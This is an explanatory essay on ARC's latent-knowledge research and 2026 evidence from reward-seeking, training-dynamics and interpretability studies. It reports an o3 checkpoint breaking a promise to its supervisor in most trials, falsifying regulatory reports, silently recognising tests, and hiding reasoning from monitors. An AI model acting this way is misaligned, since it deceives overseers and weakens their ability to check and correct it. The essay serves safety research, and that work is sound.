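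A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its view had changed. In 2025 ARC had been willing to take some logical facts as given, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess. Now it aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation. For example, it should be possible to work out how much losing its queen lowers a model's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing a number of games. ARC would take only facts about outside data as given, and would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack". The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a procedure that favors simple facts wouldn't adopt it.

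This boundary is much clearer, and ARC can test it on networks that do purely computational tasks. It also makes the project more ambitious, as the reply acknowledges. According to the reply, ARC should no longer need a way to decide which parts of a computation deserve an explanation. But ARC still has to decide which facts about the outside world to learn. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method could avoid that problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

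In practice, ARC might also be unable to observe the start of training, because a company might take a model it trained years earlier and only train it further. As Matolcsi understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

He put the chance that ARC's full plan would work at about 0%, while he thought people at ARC usually said 10–20%. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gave about 10% in *Returning to ARC* for achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano divided the plan into two bets. He considers the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, very likely to be true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding such an explanation for a trained network is not much harder than training the network was. He is more confident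 in the first, although it covers every possible computation, because the second also requires finding the explanation. If ARC fails, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

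## Which assumed failures have been seen in trained networks

ARC's conjectures cover networks that people may never train, but its counterexamples also rest on guesses about ordinary training. They suppose that a model may give whatever answers its evaluator will rate highly, that it may use concepts unlike ours, and that translating those concepts may take more and more resources as models grow. By December 2026 researchers had looked for signs of each in real networks, mostly for reasons unrelated to ARC. They had good evidence that some models aim for high scores from whatever evaluates them, mixed evidence about unfamiliar concepts, and no direct measurements of how the resources needed for translation grow.

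### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behavior more likely. The scores often come from an automated grader, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, much like ARC's two reporters.

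The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They didn't simply state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. Instead they did the following:

1. They generated thousands of fake articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers, say, double quotes in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes.
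2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotes.

If the copies follow the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model is favoring the grader. The opposing preference is essential because in early trials the documents described only one party's wishes, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same. A switch to double quotes might therefore have been an attempt to help the user.

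To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favored the grader, but the result is still a reason for caution about small differences.

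They then tested saved copies from four stages of a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, the results changed much less between stages. This counts against the idea that later copies had just become better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

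Quotation marks are harmless, so another experiment tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Stage of training | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
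|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed little, and the difference came from learning that the grader wanted honesty. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap.

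In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the late copy recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, then made the promise and broke it. ARC asks the breaker for a model that clearly knows better, and this one stated the conflict before it acted.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, on a different model with different training, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result. It does suggest that reinforcement learning can leave a model without a detectable preference for pleasing its grader.

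### How a reward-seeker differs from a human simulator

Cheating on tests and seeking reward can each occur without the other, although people often cite cheating as evidence of reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a well-known AI that steered a boat in circles to collect points, exploiting the scoring without any concept of a grader. Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, counts a model as reward-seeking if it notices that it could rig its tests but writes honest code because it thinks a grader would probably catch the cheating.

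The honest-looking coder is the better analogy for the human simulator during training. Developers see nothing to correct in its behavior, because the evaluator happens to reward the right thing. More training tasks wouldn't necessarily expose it either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model will also score well on new tasks if it correctly predicts the grader on them.

Still, the o3 experiments didn't test what happens when an evaluator has false beliefs, as a person watching faked footage of the diamond would. The late copy of o3 broke its promise because it thought the grader wanted a finished task, and breaking it could earn reward even if the grader believed nothing false. When the model was convinced that its grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. A human simulator would still repeat the human's mistake, because it has no separate policy on honesty to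 change.

Also, ARC's reporter reads another network's computation and answers questions about it, whereas o3 is a single model that carries out tasks. A closer test would train a model on questions people can answer, then ask it about cases where it demonstrably has information they lack. The o3 result shows that training can produce a model that aims at its evaluator's verdict, which is the part of the human simulator that is harder to believe, but it doesn't show a reporter passing on human errors.

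Developers also can't rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal such an aim. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's examination of Claude Opus 4.8, in which monitoring the model's internal activity revealed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Those prompts contained no mention of grading, and the model never wrote about it. This is latent knowledge about the evaluator, in ARC's sense of the term.

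### Predicting which traits will spread

The o3 measurements describe what happened in one run. To say whether the next run will go the same way, researchers need to know why a trait becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an answer from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, when offspring inherit a trait unchanged, it is:

Change in the average trait = covariance of score and trait ÷ average score

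As a hypothetical example of how a small advantage compounds, suppose that 20 of a model's 100 attempts at a task involve guessing what the grader wants. Those attempts score 0.9 on average and the others score 0.8, so the overall average is 0.82. The covariance between guessing and score is 0.016, so after one round the share of attempts that involve guessing rises by 0.016/0.82, or about two percentage points, to 22%. If the scores stayed the same, the share would reach about 72% after 20 rounds.

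If both kinds of attempt scored 0.8, the covariance would be zero and the share wouldn't change. ARC's two reporters likewise score equally under perfect labels. But a trait that doesn't raise the score can still spread if it tends to occur together with something that does, which biologists call hitchhiking.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates it in a very small model that chooses from a fixed table of actions. Reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experimenters varied how strongly an otherwise unrelated trait correlated with that quality. Traits spread when they accompanied high quality and declined when they accompanied low quality, and the equation tracked both changes closely. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, however useful it might have been. In ARC's setting, a bad reporter that scores no better than an honest one could therefore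 spread by accompanying something useful, such as greater skill at predicting people.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is a more ambitious attempt, with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks down the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

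Suppose a model has a separate strategy for each kind of task, each with a weight of 100, and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants, with a weight of 1. A strategy's weight doubles each time training rewards it. After ten rounds on one kind of task, the weights of that task's strategy and the general strategy have both doubled ten times, so the first is still 100 times larger. If the ten rounds are instead spread over ten kinds of task, each task's strategy doubles only once, to 200, while the general strategy reaches 1,024.

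An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. However rare reward-seeking was at the start, enough variety in training could make it dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the variety needed by about the same factor.

Trying to do what the developers intend is a general strategy too, and my invented arithmetic would favor it equally.

So the prediction supports the claim that training spreads broad aims, but it doesn't determine which broad aim becomes dominant. That depends on how common each aim is at the start and how often the grader and the developers disagree.

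### Whether networks use human concepts

The ontology mismatch ARC worries about most is a predictor whose concepts have no short explanation in human terms. The most optimistic evidence on this comes from Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of neural networks, and had long been pessimistic about understanding them.

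Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they have too few neurons to separate them. Cammarata now thinks this neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes much of the network's apparent messiness to flaws in its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data.

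He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 and found them broadly legible at every size. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had many neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the mild kind of mismatch, in which the network's concepts subdivide ours.

His figures for language models are preliminary. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he considers each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

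Some neurons that might seem alien in a finished network make sense once you know how they developed. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which contains neither string.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news article, reports that other researchers were unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure needn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because researchers can identify what makes a neuron respond without knowing how the network uses the neuron's output.

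testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the findings came from. A label that fits a neuron on familiar text may fail on gibberish, on malicious prompts, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This objection bears directly on the SmartVault, where the dangerous plans are the unfamiliar ones. On ordinary footage, a person would probably give the label "diamond" both to a neuron that tracks the diamond and to one that tracks its picture.

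In a network with a million poles, the unexplained 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 poles, and a few of those could represent alien concepts.

Language models learn from human writing, so one would expect them to pick up human concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it is a better place to look for unfamiliar ones. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal activity for concepts that were missing from human games but that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles.

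So a network can have useful concepts that experts lack, and experts can learn at least some of them. The study had only four players, and practice alone may explain part of their improvement. The researchers also discarded any concepts they couldn't teach to another network, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts can't be taught.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 image models and found that more capable models agreed more with each other about which images were similar. Better language models also agreed more with image models. These results are some evidence that networks are not free to represent the world in any way that works. But agreement between language and image models reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and networks could grow more alike without representing the world as humans do.

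The o3 study also offers some indirect evidence. Its documents described graders, users and developers in ordinary human terms, and the model's behavior changed accordingly. Højmark and colleagues had expected this, because any capable model has reason to represent who it talks to and what scores it. The experiment suggests that the model shares human concepts for a few roles central to its situation, but it provides little evidence about concepts for physical events in a vault.

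### What translation costs as models grow

The complexity penalty fails when translating the predictor's concepts is more complex than simulating a person, so it matters how much more complex translation becomes as the predictor grows. The closest thing to a verdict from interpretability researchers is Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while partial explanations, made by translating internal activity into text, are proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

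*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Two leading teams have therefore moved away from seeking complete explanations, which fits ARC's fear that networks are complicated inside. But Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as the need to investigate misbehavior in current models. And a direct translator doesn't have to explain most of the computation, as long as it finds the diamond.

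*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for turning a network's activity into text. One model reads a list of numbers from inside the network and describes it in words. A second model tries to reconstruct the numbers from the words alone. The two are trained together and rewarded more for closer reconstructions. In three Claude models of different sizes and generations, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

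This closely resembles the most popular idea in ARC's contest, which ARC rejected because a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Nothing in these autoencoders' training rewards plain or faithful English, so their text could hide information in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the text read as plausible interpretations, not a private code, at least at this scale, and they confirmed their case studies by other methods. The result makes ARC's counterexample look less inevitable but doesn't rule it out, because readable text could still carry hidden information alongside its ordinary meaning.

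The autoencoder is ambiguous evidence about how large a translator must be. Both of its models start as copies of the network they interpret, so the translator is as large as the predictor at every scale. But most of that size comes from the copying, and ARC's calculation would depend on how much the translator had to learn beyond what it copied.

Other translators are much smaller. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It still needs only one linear map, a fixed table of multipliers, per layer. If a layer's activity is a list of n numbers and the map produces another list of n, the table has n² entries. The number of weights in the layer also grows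 roughly as n², so the map's share of the total stays about the same as n increases.

A constant share helps competitiveness because translation never adds much overhead. But it makes the complexity penalty less useful, because a translator that grows in proportion to the predictor will eventually be larger than a human simulator of fixed size, and the penalty will then favor the simulator.

The lens may also reach only part of what a model does. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that it revealed a sparse "workspace" of concepts that the model can put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning, separate from more automatic processing. The predictor's knowledge of the theft might be easy to translate if it were in the workspace, but could be much harder to read if it stayed in the automatic part.

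How much a translation leaves out matters as much as how large it is. In 2024 the usual tool was the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with this version typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Goodfire's more recent work keeps the original neurons. In models that use only some of their parts for each word, testingthewaters reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the prediction error by 2.9%.

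Bushnaq warns that small changes in error can hide large losses in what a model has learned. If each doubling of training computation lowered the error by 3%, a rise of 2.9% would cancel almost one doubling. In that last doubling, the model might have learned the facts that ordinary text seldom requires, which would probably include facts about a theft nobody has seen before.

None of these studies measures how the length of a single concept's definition, such as that of an object's location, changes as the network grows. The closest evidence, from Cammarata's image models, suggests that even a mild mismatch could make a definition long. If a small network had one car neuron and a network with 300 times the capacity had 300 neurons for different kinds of car, a translator for "car" would have to list all 300. Each entry would be simple, but the list would still grow with the network. But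 the large network might also keep a general car neuron, in which case the definition wouldn't grow. Researchers could check this in existing models.

### Sightings and failed searches

One clear observation of a failure is enough to make a counterexample realistic. The o3 experiments showed a model aiming at its evaluator's verdict, so a builder can't dismiss such a model as purely hypothetical. The failed replication on Olmo 3 doesn't change this, though it matters for estimating how often such models arise.

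A failed search proves much less, as the o3 run shows. Someone who tested only the early copy would have found a 16-point difference between the two beliefs about the grader and might have concluded that the problem was minor. Further training of the same model raised the difference to 78 points. A more careful inspection of the early copy might not have revealed the problem, as Yudkowsky warned about such cases.

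Models have also become harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A search that relied on written reasoning would therefore reveal less about these models than about the older ones.

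A failed search is even weaker evidence against alien concepts, because researchers have to recognize what they find. They can overlook a concept they have no word for, or label it as the nearest human one. Most of the evidence also comes from networks trained on human language and images. We have less reason to expect human concepts in a predictor trained on data from thousands of sensors in a building that no person fully understands.
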